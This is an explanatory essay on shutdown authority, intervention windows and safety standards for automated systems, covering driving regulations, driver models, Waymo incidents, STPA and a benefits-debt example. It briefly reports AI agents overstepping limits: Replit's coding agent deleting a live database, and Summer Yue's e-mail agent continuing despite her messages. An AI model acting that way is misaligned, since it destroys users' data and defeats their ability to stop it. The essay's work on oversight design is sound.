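| EU AI Act | The organisation using a high-risk system; its provider; public authorities | The organisation's own use of it, if there is reason to see a risk; its availability on the market |
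| Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Any head of a central government agency | A system's operation, to prevent imminent harm to life or body |
| Korea's Framework Act on AI | The Minister of Science and ICT | A breach of safety duties, after an investigation |
| Vietnam's Law on AI | Developers, providers and state agencies | A system, after a serious incident |
| China's 2023 measures on generative AI | Providers and regulators | Illegal content; a service, in serious cases or if its provider refuses to correct it |
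| China's 2026 measures on human-like AI | Providers and regulators | A service, because of a major security threat or on similar grounds to the 2023 measures |
| California's AI Transparency Act | The provider that licensed the system | A licensee's use, if the licensee has removed the system's ability to label AI content |

Only the EU act, the first Korean act and the Vietnamese law provide a way to stop a running system. In the EU, the organisation using the system and the overseer it appoints under the act's oversight article have that power. Public authorities can remove a system from the market, but they can't operate its stop function.

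The figure of seven in forty needs some care because the forty include thirteen state laws on companion chatbots, none of which requires a stop, and about a dozen voluntary codes, standards and company policies. Perez also leaves out laws on activities that now involve AI, such as driving. California's motor vehicle department suspended Pony.ai's permit for driverless testing in 2021, so vehicle law is the first place to look for who could have stopped a driverless car.

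Those with legal power over a system, or legal duties for it, may not have the technical means to stop it. Under the first Korean act, a company must obey a request for an emergency shutdown unless it has good cause not to. But the minister can only recommend that companies build the shutdown function, so a company may receive a valid request that it has no quick way to carry out. Under the EU act, a firm that puts its own name on a high-risk system can take over the original provider's legal duties, even if the original provider still runs the underlying model and is better able to stop it.

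Using authority can also take time. A US workplace safety inspector who finds an imminent danger can't close the plant. The Secretary of Labor has to ask a federal court for an order, and the danger continues while the court decides. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, California required refinery employers to authorize every employee to recommend a shutdown and the operator in charge of a unit to order one. A worker there who notices a danger can report it to someone nearby who can act on it.

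### Money, staff and evidence

An agency with the power to stop a system still needs evidence that it should, and the developer often has most of that evidence. According to Perez, organisations that deploy AI models generally can't inspect them and depend on the provider's account. The EU has a panel of independent scientists who can warn about a dangerous general-purpose model, but they need the European Commission's help to compel access to the model. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office. Neither law ensures that the office has the expertise or authority to do anything about those incidents.

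Going to court takes money and patience. LinkedIn and hiQ, a company that was automatically copying data from LinkedIn's site, litigated for more than five years over whether LinkedIn could block hiQ's access. Few people who receive a wrong debt notice could afford a dispute that long.

Stopping a useful system can also be too disruptive if nobody can stop only the harmful part. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. It used export-control powers because it had no specific power to halt an AI system. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Global access returned by July 1.

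A benefits office could face a similar problem. Suppose its program calculates 3,000 benefit payments a week and also sends debt notices, and one switch controls both. The office's ten caseworkers can each calculate 60 payments a week by hand, or 600 in total. If the office used the switch to prevent two wrong notices, 2,400 people would go unpaid that week. The office has the means and the authority to stop the program, but without 40 more trained caseworkers or a separate switch for the notices, it would have good reason to leave the program running.

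## Which agent to compare the system with

An automated system may be unable to prevent a harm only because its developer gave it sensors so poor that almost any person would have done better. Another system may fail to prevent a harm it could have prevented and still do far better than the people it replaces. To judge either system, an investigator needs a reference agent, which is a real or modelled agent whose performance sets the standard.

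Suppose a benefits program sends 25 wrong debt notices in every 10,000, and the office has estimated how many each of four possible reference agents would send. (The numbers are invented.)

| Reference agent | Wrong notices per 10,000 | Does the program meet the standard? |
|---|---|---|
| An average caseworker | 60 | Yes |
| A competent and careful caseworker | 30 | Yes |
| The same program at its own best | 20 | No |
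| The best program available | 10 | No |

The average caseworker is the easiest standard to measure, but the average includes people who are tired or careless, just as the average for drivers includes people who are drunk or looking at a phone. A competent and careful caseworker is closer to what people expect of each other, but nobody can observe a typical careful person directly, so regulators have to build a model of one. The best available program shows what is technically possible, but that standard rises whenever a competitor releases something better. Comparing a program with its own best performance helps find faults. If someone switched off the check for duplicate wage entries for a night, the office should want to know, even if no caseworker would have spotted the duplicates. But a developer could meet this standard more easily by building a program that can do less.

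Whoever sets the standard also has to decide how much time and information the reference agent gets. A careful caseworker with half an hour for each file would release fewer wrong notices than the same person with two and a half minutes.

### Regulation 157

Driving regulators have worked out such a comparison in the most detail. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) is an amended version of the first international rules for approving an automated driving system, which they adopted in 2021. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer and control speed for long periods on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, with a barrier between the two directions of traffic. Amendments raised the speed limit from 60 km/h to 130 km/h.

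Under the regulation, the system must not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". An annex bases the line between preventable and unpreventable collisions on the simulated performance of a competent and careful human driver, though it recognizes that the system may be able to prevent some collisions that such a driver could not. The main text also requires the system to avoid any collision it can safely avoid without causing another, with no reference to a human driver. The regulation combines a human standard with one based on the system's own ability. A car that hits something no careful driver could have avoided meets the human standard, but if the car could have stopped, its manufacturer may still have to explain why it didn't.

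Some requirements are more specific. The system must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle from any speed at which it operates. Up to 60 km/h, it must avoid an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses at no more than 5 km/h, even though pedestrians aren't allowed on these roads. If a slower vehicle cuts in and keeps its speed, the system must avoid a collision when

time to collision > v/(2 × 6) + 0.35 s

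Here v is the difference between the two speeds in metres per second, and the time to collision is the gap divided by v. The gap shrinks by v²/12 metres while braking at 6 m/s² removes the speed difference, and dividing this distance by v gives the first term. The 0.35 seconds allow for detecting the danger and building up the braking. The formula applies when the other vehicle's front tyre is 0.3 m over the lane marking, if its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

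If the automated car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and the other car at 20 m/s, the limit is 1.18 seconds, which corresponds to a gap of 11.8 m.

### Two modelled drivers

The annex offers two modelled drivers as guidance on which situations are preventable. The guidance covers a vehicle cutting in, a vehicle ahead changing lanes to reveal an obstacle, and a vehicle ahead braking suddenly. An analyst simulates the situation with a modelled driver in control, and if that driver crashes, the situation counts as unpreventable. Both modelled drivers can brake but not steer.

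| | Reaction-time model | Fuzzy safety model |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of danger in a cut-in | The other vehicle's centre is more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane | The vehicles' speeds and positions indicate a possible collision |
| Perception delay | 0.4 s | None |
| Reaction delay | 0.75 s | 0.75 s |
| Braking | 7.6 m/s² (0.774 g), only if a collision is less than 2 s away | Up to 4 m/s² as a precaution, up to 6 m/s² in an emergency |
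| Time to build up full braking | 0.6 s | About 0.5 s |

In the cut-in above, the driver in the reaction-time model gets 11.5 m closer to the other car before braking, about another 5.5 m closer while the braking builds up and another 3.9 m closer at full braking, so this driver needs a gap of about 21 m when the other car first moves away from its usual position. If that car is 1.8 m wide, in a 3.5 m lane, and moves sideways at 1.5 m/s, it will be 0.3 m over the line about half a second later, when the gap is down to about 16 m. The formula requires the system to avoid a collision if the gap at that moment is at least 11.8 m, so between 12 and 16 m the system has to prevent a collision that the modelled human could not.

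The fuzzy model gets its name from fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. It grades the danger between 0 and 1 and brakes accordingly. For the same two speeds, and an automated car that has not yet started to slow down, the regulation's equations give these results:

| Gap to the other car | Braking in the fuzzy model |
|---|---|
| More than 110 m | None |
| 90 m | 2.1 m/s² |
| 20 to 71 m | 4.0 m/s² |
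| 18 m | 5.0 m/s² |
| Less than 15.8 m | 6.0 m/s² |

The model brakes only if the other car, at its current sideways speed, would reach the automated car's path before the automated car passes it. At a gap of 90 m, passing takes about 10 seconds. A car 1.5 m to the side that drifts over at 0.2 m/s would reach the path in 7.5 seconds, so it would trigger braking even if its driver did not intend to change lanes.

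### Drivers who anticipate

The fuzzy model comes from researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Mattas, Albano and colleagues (2022), in *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, compared it with the reaction-time model, the cut-in formula and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules from Intel and Mobileye. RSS starts from the idea that a car can't guarantee it will never be in an accident, but can follow rules that keep it from causing one. One rule sets the minimum distance behind another car:

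vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/2b − w²/2c

The following car's speed is v and the leading car's is w. The formula assumes that the follower accelerates at a during its reaction time ρ and then brakes at b, while the leader brakes at c. If both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, the reaction time is 0.5 s, and a, b and c are 2, 4 and 7 m/s², the follower needs a gap of 36.8 m. With no acceleration and equally strong brakes, it would need only 10 m, so most of the gap comes from pessimistic assumptions about braking.

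In three of the four models (RSS, the cut-in formula and the reaction-time model), the driver does nothing until there is a clear danger, and then brakes hard. Real drivers often ease off earlier to avoid an emergency, which the fuzzy model is meant to reproduce. Mattas and colleagues found that anticipation greatly reduced the number of unpreventable situations. After checking the models' classifications against real traffic, they judged the fuzzy model the most suitable. However, they had designed it themselves, and the traffic data showed everyday driving on German motorways, where drivers seldom have to react to an emergency.

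### A test on 38 near-crashes

*Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2025) tested both modelled drivers on more dangerous situations, using 38 near-crashes from a US study that had recorded more than 3,000 volunteers driving. In each one, a slower vehicle cut in and the volunteer braked in time. The researchers reconstructed the movements from video, removed the volunteer's braking and let each modelled driver respond instead.

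| | Reaction-time model | Fuzzy safety model |
|---|---|---|
| Braked earlier than the volunteer | 7 | 28 |
| Braked later, without a crash | 24 | 10 |
| Braked later and crashed | 3 | 0 |
| Did not brake, without a crash | 4 | 0 |
| Median difference in timing | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |

If nobody had braked, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash. The reaction-time model crashed in 3 of those 24. In all three, the other vehicle moved sideways fairly quickly. The model uses the same delays for a sudden swerve as for a slow drift, but people seem to react faster when a situation is more urgent.

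The fuzzy model, by contrast, sometimes brakes too early. In five events it braked more than 2 seconds before the volunteer, and in one it braked for a vehicle that was still two lanes away. By the time of a real cut-in, the modelled driver may already have slowed down in response to a drift that a careful person would have ignored. A regulator who relied on this model could therefore classify a crash as preventable when even a careful person would have crashed, while one who relied on the reaction-time model could excuse a car for a crash that ordinary volunteers had avoided.

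Olleja and colleagues conclude that the reaction-time model is neither competent nor careful. That may be a little harsh, because the volunteers had avoided a crash in all 38 events and the researchers left out cases involving distraction or steering. Even a perfect model of a careful driver might crash in a few events chosen because the real driver escaped. However, two-thirds of the volunteers were under 35, and younger drivers tend to notice hazards more slowly, so the volunteers did not set an especially high standard. The researchers recommend testing such models on crashes as well as near-crashes, which would reduce the bias from including only successes.

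### Probabilities instead of a single answer

Both of the regulation's models always produce the same result for the same situation, but a driver may react in 0.7 seconds on one day and 1.3 on another. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (De Gelder and Op den Camp, 2023) therefore uses probabilities for both of the regulation's terms, "reasonably foreseeable" and "preventable".

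To decide what is foreseeable, they choose a rate, such as once in 100 hours of driving, and look for limits that traffic would exceed only that often. Their data come from 63 hours of driving on one Dutch research institute's test route, during which the car ahead slowed down 1,300 times. They estimate how hard the car ahead might brake both by smoothing the whole set of observations and by fitting a curve to the tenth with the hardest braking.

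| How often traffic would exceed the limit | Limit from all observations | Limit from the hardest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 10 hours | 3.01 m/s² | 2.34 m/s² |
| Once in 100 hours | 5.41 m/s² | 3.36 m/s² |

If the threshold for foreseeability is once in 100 hours, a car ahead that brakes at an average of 4 m/s² is foreseeable by one method but not by the other. More data would probably help, since 63 hours is too little to estimate an event that happens once in 100. The choice of threshold matters more for a fleet than for a single driver. A thousand cars that each drove for 10 hours a day would together encounter a once-in-100-hours event about 100 times a day, and it would be strange for their operator to call something that frequent unforeseeable. De Gelder and Op den Camp accept that large fleets may need a much lower rate.

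To decide whether a collision is preventable, they simulate the same situation repeatedly with a driver who can brake at up to 6 m/s². The driver's reaction time averages 0.92 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.28 seconds. They treat the collision as reasonably preventable if the driver crashes in fewer than half of the simulations. For example, if the car ahead loses 85 percent of its speed, decelerating at an average of 5 m/s², the collision is preventable when the cars start at 20 m/s but not when they start at 30 m/s.

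The threshold of one half is a choice, and it could excuse a lot of harm. If careful drivers would avoid a crash 45% of the time, the method classifies it as not reasonably preventable. An injured person could fairly object that a careful driver would have had nearly an even chance of avoiding it.

One can also compare the system with the driver across a category of situations. In the simulations, the driver crashed in about 21 of every 10,000 cut-ins. A car that crashed in only 10 would do better overall, even if a careful driver would have avoided all 10. De Gelder and Op den Camp leave open whether the public would accept such a car. They also point out that requiring a car to handle every situation a careful driver can handle may delay cars that would make the roads safer overall.

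For the same reason, a low crash rate doesn't show whether a particular crash was preventable. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research organisation funded by insurers, reported that driverless cars had a crash rate 68 percent lower than human drivers did. At that rate, driverless cars would have 32 crashes where human drivers would have 100. That is strong evidence in favour of the cars as a group, but a careful driver might have avoided all 32 crashes or none of them. An investigator has to examine each crash to find out.

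### The collision in Santa Monica

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in the United States, compares its system with a modelled driver called NIEON (a non-impaired road user with eyes on the conflict). This driver is not drunk or drowsy and is already looking in the right direction, so the standard is higher than the average driver. Olleja and colleagues describe the modelled driver as responding when events contradict what the driver expected. The response time can therefore depend on how the situation develops, unlike the fixed delays in the reaction-time model. Olleja and colleagues recommend considering this approach but did not test it on their near-crashes.

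In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who came out from behind a stopped vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, California. According to Waymo, the car braked from about 17 mph to less than 6 mph before contact. In the company's model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so a car at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy it has at 14 mph.

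A rough calculation assumes that both drivers started at 17 mph and braked at a constant 0.8 g, with the same point of contact. The difference between hitting the child at 6 mph and at 14 mph is then about 2 m of braking distance, or 0.27 seconds of delay. Waymo's figures don't determine the car's own delay, so the table assumes 0.3 seconds and is an illustration, not a reconstruction of the crash.

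| | Waymo car | Modelled attentive human |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before braking | 0.30 s | 0.57 s |
| Distance before braking | 2.3 m | 4.3 m |
| Braking distance before contact | 3.2 m | 1.2 m |
| Speed at contact | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| Highest speed from which it could have stopped in time | 16 mph | 13 mph |

If the car's delay was 0.5 seconds instead, the last row changes only to 16.3 and 13.6 mph. The assumption of a fixed point of contact matters more, because the child was moving and might have been somewhere else by the time a slower car arrived.

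Waymo's comparison starts when the child appeared. At 17 mph, neither the car nor a human driver could have avoided the collision from that point, but the car did much better than the human. If the comparison starts earlier, when the driver chose a speed near the school, the answer depends on how fast a careful person would have been going. At 12 mph, even the human, who reacts more slowly, would have stopped in time. Waymo's car could have stopped if it had been going about 1 mph slower.

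Critics of Waymo's comparison argue that a careful driver would have slowed down before any child appeared. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation into whether the car had used appropriate caution near the school. Waymo's 14 mph figure can't be used to answer that question if the modelled driver started at the car's speed. But the critics need evidence of how fast careful people drive past that school at that time of day. If most drive at 17 mph, the claim that a careful human would have prevented the collision is weaker, though the regulator might still want both people and cars to slow down.

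An investigator could find out by measuring drivers' speeds on the same street on other mornings, with similar parked cars and similar numbers of children. She would also need the assumptions behind Waymo's model, since a small change in the assumed human reaction time could change its 14 mph estimate considerably. With the assumptions above, a human delay of 0.47 seconds instead of 0.57 would reduce the speed at contact to about 11.6 mph.

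### The 2026 UN rules

In June 2026 the United Nations adopted broader rules for automated driving, UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26. The UN issues these two kinds of rules under separate treaties, and not every country has joined both. The guidance does not specify how to compare a system with a human driver.

Regulators had a good reason to leave the choice open. A city taxi has to deal with cyclists, junctions and children near schools, and a model of motorway braking is of little use for those. Regulation 157's models also turned out to have serious weaknesses, which would have been harder to correct if every country had made the models compulsory.

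However, a manufacturer that can choose the method can choose an undemanding one. Suppose a car crashes in a simulated cut-in with a fast sideways movement. The manufacturer could use the reaction-time model to argue that the crash was unpreventable, while a rival with the same result might use the fuzzy model and have to improve its car. An approval authority can limit this by agreeing on the modelled driver before it sees the car's results, and by requiring evidence that the model behaves like real drivers in similar situations. It should also agree on when the comparison starts, because a model that only reacts to emergencies can't show whether the car should have slowed down earlier.

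### Whether a more capable machine should meet a higher standard

In the earlier example of an obstacle 45 m ahead, an automated car could stop in 38.6 m and a human driver needed 58.6 m. Suppose the automated car brakes late because of a software fault and hits the obstacle. If the standard is only what a human could do, the car meets it, and the standard gives its manufacturer no reason to fix the fault. People who favour a higher standard find this unacceptable, because the car could have prevented the harm at almost no cost. They can also point out that a manufacturer can often correct a fault in every car at once, whereas what one driver learns from an accident does little to improve anyone else's driving.

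Opponents worry that a higher standard would encourage worse designs. Suppose a rival sells a car that always needs 50 m to stop, and it hits the same obstacle. A standard based on each car's own ability would excuse the rival, whose car did the best it could, and fault the manufacturer of the better car. A company could then reduce its liability by using cheaper sensors. Comparing both cars with the best system available would remove this advantage, but a company designing a car today can't know what the best system will be when the car reaches the road. Mattas and colleagues also warn that regulators who set arbitrary requirements on how a car should operate may force manufacturers into worse designs. For example, a car that brakes at every small movement in the next lane could annoy its passengers and endanger the drivers behind it.

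The two sides disagree less if the standard for approving a car is separate from the standard for finding faults in it. An authority can require every car to do at least as well as a competent and careful human, which gives manufacturers a fixed target. After a crash, investigators can still compare the car with its own best performance and require the manufacturer to correct any fault they find, without concluding that the car should not have been approved. The human minimum is useful even for a car that brakes faster than any person, because a person may be better at noticing that parked cars outside a school could hide a child.

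This doesn't settle how far the minimum should rise as machines improve, which depends partly on the cost of meeting a higher standard. If a manufacturer has already developed and tested a software update that would let its older cars stop in time, leaving those cars without it is hard to justify. If the older cars would need new sensors, the manufacturer has a better argument for keeping the old standard, at least while those cars remain safer than the people who would otherwise be driving.

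## How to design a system so that its errors can be stopped in time

A designer can look in advance for an agent able to avert each harm and, if there isn't one, change the system. The procedure has four steps:

1. List the harms the system could cause, and the hazardous states that could lead to each.
2. Calculate the intervention window for each state.
3. Name an agent with the information, means and authority to act within that window.
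4. If there is no such agent, change the design and go through the list again, because the change may create new hazardous states.

| Hazardous state | Window | Who could act in time | Change to the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong notice is waiting in a batch of 400 | Two working days, or 2.4 minutes per notice | Nobody, since checking a file takes 5 minutes | A rule that holds back notices with duplicate wage entries |
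| The office is about to collect a debt that the claimant disputes | 28 days | The claimant, if the office registers her objection in time | Suspend collection on the day an objection arrives |
| A trading program sends unwanted orders, as at Knight Capital | About one second before it passes its limit | No person | An automatic block at the limit |
| A driverless taxi has stopped in a junction | The minutes until a fire engine needs to pass | A remote operator, unless many cars need help at once | Let the car pull over without asking |

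The window can shrink when a lot of work arrives at once, so designers should calculate it for the busiest day they expect.

### Finding the missing controls

The list of hazardous states is the hardest part to get right. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, argues that engineers' traditional search for parts that might break misses many modern accidents. Her model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a control problem. Designers state the constraints that the system must never violate, then ask who or what enforces each one.

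Leveson's main example is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warming it with ethylbenzene, which reacted unexpectedly with the catalyst and produced gas. When the liquid in a nearby vessel rose too high, a protection system closed the gas outlet to keep liquid out of the flare. This trapped the gas, and the pressure rose until the reactor exploded. The protection system had worked as its designers intended, so testing that device alone would have revealed no fault.

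STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is a method for finding such hazards in advance. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives practical directions for using it. A benefits office could apply the method's four steps to its debt program as follows.

The office begins by identifying losses and the hazards behind them. For example, a claimant may pay money she doesn't owe (a loss) because the office is collecting a debt nobody has verified (a hazard). Inverting the hazard gives the constraint that the office must not collect a debt until someone has verified it. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) derives constraints for advanced AI in the same way, including that safeguards must always match or exceed the abilities and autonomy of the model in use.

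Next, the office draws a diagram of who controls what, and what information comes back. The program controls the notices, the caseworkers control the program, and managers control the caseworkers' time. The information that comes back should include claimants' objections.

The office then considers how each control action could be unsafe. Dobbe lists four kinds of control error, and all of them can affect an order to suspend collection:

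| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes a necessary action | A claimant objects, and collection continues |
| Someone takes an unsafe action | The order suspends the wrong account, and the claimant's next benefit payment stops |
| The timing is wrong | The order arrives the day after the office has taken the money |
| The action ends too soon or lasts too long | Collection resumes before anyone has decided the appeal |

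Finally, the office works out how each error could occur. For example, collection might continue after an objection because objections arrive in a mailbox that isn't linked to the collection program. The missing control is that link, and a search for broken parts would not reveal that it is missing because the mailbox and the program both work.

STPA is useful for AI partly because almost anything can be a controller in its diagrams. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) includes people, teams, ordinary programs and agents built on language models as controllers. Analysts can also apply STPA to a system already in use, though Leveson warns that they then have fewer ways to remove the hazards they find.

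The evidence that STPA finds more than older methods is still limited. Leveson reports a comparison at a fertiliser plant between STPA and HAZOP, a standard method that looks for deviations from normal operation. An experienced HAZOP team had made 436 recommendations but missed the need to cut off a gas supply valve in one kind of shutdown, an omission that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. The researchers concluded that HAZOP had not adequately considered some causes. However, the comparison covered only one plant, and Leveson developed STPA.

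No method makes up for a false belief that everyone shares. At Moerdijk, designers and operators alike thought that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Earlier tests had supported this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests. Leveson therefore recommends recording the assumptions behind an analysis and watching for changes that make them false. For the debt program, one such assumption might be that each employer reports wages once a month.

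### When approval by a person is not a safeguard

Many designs depend on a person to approve each decision before it takes effect. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a proposed framework for AI in software security, compares the time available for a decision with the time a competent person needs to review it. If the review takes longer than the time available, human approval is not a safeguard. The designer then has to choose between adding an automatic safeguard, allowing more time, or not automating that decision.

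One automatic safeguard is what Ghanem calls an action envelope, in which an accountable person decides in advance what the program may do alone and within what limits. Anything outside those limits waits for approval, and if it can't wait, the program may not do it. A benefits office could let its program hold back a suspicious notice for up to seven days but never let it take money without approval.

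Ghanem uses five criteria to decide how much a program may do alone.

| Criterion | What the designer asks | Taking €1,800 from a claimant |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence | How bad is the harm if the action is wrong? | She may be unable to pay her rent |
| Reversibility | Can someone undo the action, and how quickly? | A refund takes weeks and may come after an eviction |
| Time-criticality | Is the window shorter than a competent review? | No, the office can wait |
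| Verifiability | Can something independent of the program check the result? | Yes, the employer's own payroll records |
| Adversarial exposure | Could someone manipulate the inputs, or does the action change the safeguards? | An employer could report false wages |

Under Ghanem's rules, a person should approve this action, because the harm is serious and hard to reverse and there is time for a proper review. The reviewer should also form a view before seeing the program's recommendation. A program may run without supervision only if its actions do little harm and are quick to undo, easy to check and hard to manipulate, as when it sorts alerts. If actions are too fast for review but are reversible or easy to check, the program may take them within set limits, while someone audits a sample and can stop the program. If nobody can check the result independently and the harm would be serious,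 the program should only advise. People should always decide whether to change a program's limits.

Ghanem considers reversibility the most important of the five. An action counts as reversible if someone can undo it within a time the organisation can tolerate. For public decisions, what matters is surely how long the claimant can wait. An office may be content to refund money within six weeks, but the claimant has to pay her rent on the first of the month.

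The framework forbids automating any action that is hard to reverse, hard to check and too fast for review. This rule makes sense for debt collection, but it leaves a gap when a car can avoid a pedestrian only by swerving within half a second. Forbidding the car to swerve automatically would leave the pedestrian dependent on a slower human driver. Ghanem accepts that physical systems, where reversal is often impossible, need separate treatment. Each organisation must also set its own thresholds, and no experiment has yet tested the framework.

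### Ways to gain time

Slowing a system down usually gives people more time to stop it. A slower car can be closer to an obstacle and still stop in time, and a rate limit does something similar for software. With a limit of ten deletions a minute, a user who needs a minute to reach the computer loses ten e-mails instead of the 120 in the earlier example. But the limit also slows down deletions she wants, so deleting 3,000 messages will take five hours.

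In a staged release, the operator tries the system on a small scale first, so that a fault harms fewer people before someone finds it. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes a staged release for driverless cars. A manufacturer has to test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to offer a commercial service. Each phase requires at least 50,000 miles for light vehicles. A fault that causes a crash every 10,000 miles would almost certainly appear within that distance, but one that causes a crash every million miles would have only about a 5 percent chance of appearing. Staged release works best against common faults. For rarer ones, the California rules let the department restrict a company's fleet size, speed or area later.

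A holding period delays the harmful part of a decision until people have had a chance to object. It suits decisions that take something away, such as collecting a debt, where a 14-day delay does the office little harm. The same delay in paying a benefit could leave someone without food.

When nobody can stop an action in time, a backup may still let people restore what it destroyed. After Replit's coding agent deleted a live database, a stored copy made recovery possible. According to Ghanem, the company then separated test data from live data, improved its recovery tools and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. A backup is of little use if the agent can delete it too, or if nobody has tried restoring it.

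Dobbe passes on three principles from Leveson's work. Operators should have more than one way to keep the system safe, so that one error can't block them. They should be able to act in small steps, with time and feedback between steps. They should also be able to see reversible errors before the damage becomes permanent. Summer Yue's e-mail agent didn't meet the first principle, since her messages didn't stop it and her only other option was to run to the computer.

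### A thousand notices a day

Suppose a benefits program issues 1,000 debt notices a day, and a fault makes 5 percent of them wrong. Staff check 20 notices a day at random, recognise every error they see, and halt the program when they find their fifth wrong notice. They find one a day on average, so they halt the program around day five, after it has issued about 250 wrong notices.

If the office collects immediately, about 250 people have wrongly lost money by then. If it waits until day 15 to collect, it still has more than a week to withdraw the notices. The practical solution is to withdraw all 5,000, correct the fault and run the program again, because the office has identified only five of the wrong notices, and checking the 4,900 unchecked notices at 20 a day would take 245 days. Withdrawing them all delays about 4,750 correct notices, but nobody loses money wrongly.

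Chance can delay the halt. Staff will take more than ten days to find the fifth error about 3 percent of the time, and more than 14 days about 0.15 percent of the time.

The average number of wrong notices before the halt has a simple formula:

(errors needed for a halt) ÷ (share of notices checked)

Here that is 5 ÷ 0.02, or 250. The error rate isn't in the formula because a rarer fault takes longer to find, which delays the halt, but produces fewer wrong notices each day.

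| Design | Wrong notices before the halt | Days to halt if 5% are wrong | Days to halt if 1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 notices a day, 20 checked, halt at fifth error | 250 | 5 | 25 |
| Same, but 100 checked | 50 | 1 | 5 |
| Same as first row, but halt at second error | 100 | 2 | 10 |
| Same as first row, but only 100 notices issued a day | 25 | 5 | 25 |

At an error rate of 1 percent, the original design halts on day 25 on average, too late for a 14-day hold. By then the office would have collected on the notices from the first 11 days, about 110 of them wrong. The office could lengthen the hold to 30 days or check 100 notices a day.

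Halting at the second error requires no extra staff time, but it would often stop a program that was working acceptably. If the office tolerates an error rate of 0.5 percent and checks 20 notices a day, it would find a second error about every 20 days in a program running at that rate. Counting only recent errors would reduce these false alarms but make slow faults harder to detect.

### Where a system can safely stop

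The debt program can stop at any time without much harm if it does nothing else. Many other systems must first reach a safe state, in which people can leave them stopped without causing further harm. A driverless car parked at the kerb is normally in a safe state, but one stopped in a junction may not be.

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and darkened many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog, and some cars waited in already congested streets. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* reports 63 cases of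 cars stopped in intersections. Waymo told a hearing at City Hall that it had about 70 dispatchers on duty at any time for its whole fleet, which Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) puts at more than 2,500 cars.

A hypothetical example shows how quickly such a backlog can grow. If 70 dispatchers each answer two requests a minute, they can handle 140 a minute. If 200 arrive each minute, the queue grows by 60 a minute. After ten minutes, a car that sends a request waits more than four minutes for an answer.

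Stopping to ask is a sensible precaution for one robotaxi, but it works badly when many do it at once. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing them might have required moving particular cars first. That is difficult for an operator that treats each car as independent.

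At 5:46 p.m. the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was blocking a fire truck on its way to a fire, according to Mass Transit's *CA* (2026). Waymo paused its service at 6 p.m. and told its cars to pull over and park. It was still carrying passengers and monitoring the situation at 4 p.m., so it probably could have prevented some of the obstruction by pausing earlier.

CBS News says the cars lost contact with Waymo when the mobile network failed, while Waymo blames the surge in requests for the problem. Either way, some cars would not leave a dangerous position until they received a response from outside the car. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without a mobile connection, but that regulators required them to have one.

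The surge also delayed answers on Waymo's hotline for emergency services, according to a hearing summary by the San Francisco County Transportation Authority. The hotline should have given firefighters a second way to get a car moved, but the same event overloaded both. Designers who add a backup need to check whether one cause could disable both it and the main system.

Waymo has since given its cars more information about power cuts. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* reports that the company can now send instructions directly to cars during a widespread outage. California's new rules require companies to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds and to direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of local officials closing it off. These measures depend on communication, so a car also needs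 a safe way to proceed if it loses its connection.

A safe place to wait may not stay safe. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that during the 2026 Fourth of July celebrations, idling Waymo cars ran out of battery in heavy traffic and blocked it for hours. The mayor then asked the state for standards covering major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). A car that kept enough charge in reserve could leave the road before its battery ran out.

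### Reducing a harm that no one can avoid

Some harms develop too quickly for anyone to prevent, but the designer can still make them less severe. In Santa Monica, a Waymo car could not stop in time to avoid a child, but it braked to about 6 mph before hitting the child. Thubron reports in *NHTSA opens investigation into Waymo after robotaxi hits child near school* that the child had only minor injuries and walked to the sidewalk. The company called the emergency services, and the car pulled over and waited for the police.

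A benefits office can reduce claimants' losses from mistaken debts by collecting debts gradually. If it takes €1,800 at once, a claimant who proves the debt wrong two months later has been without the whole amount. If it takes €150 a month, she has lost €300 by then, is less likely to have missed her rent, and has had more time to stop the rest from being taken.

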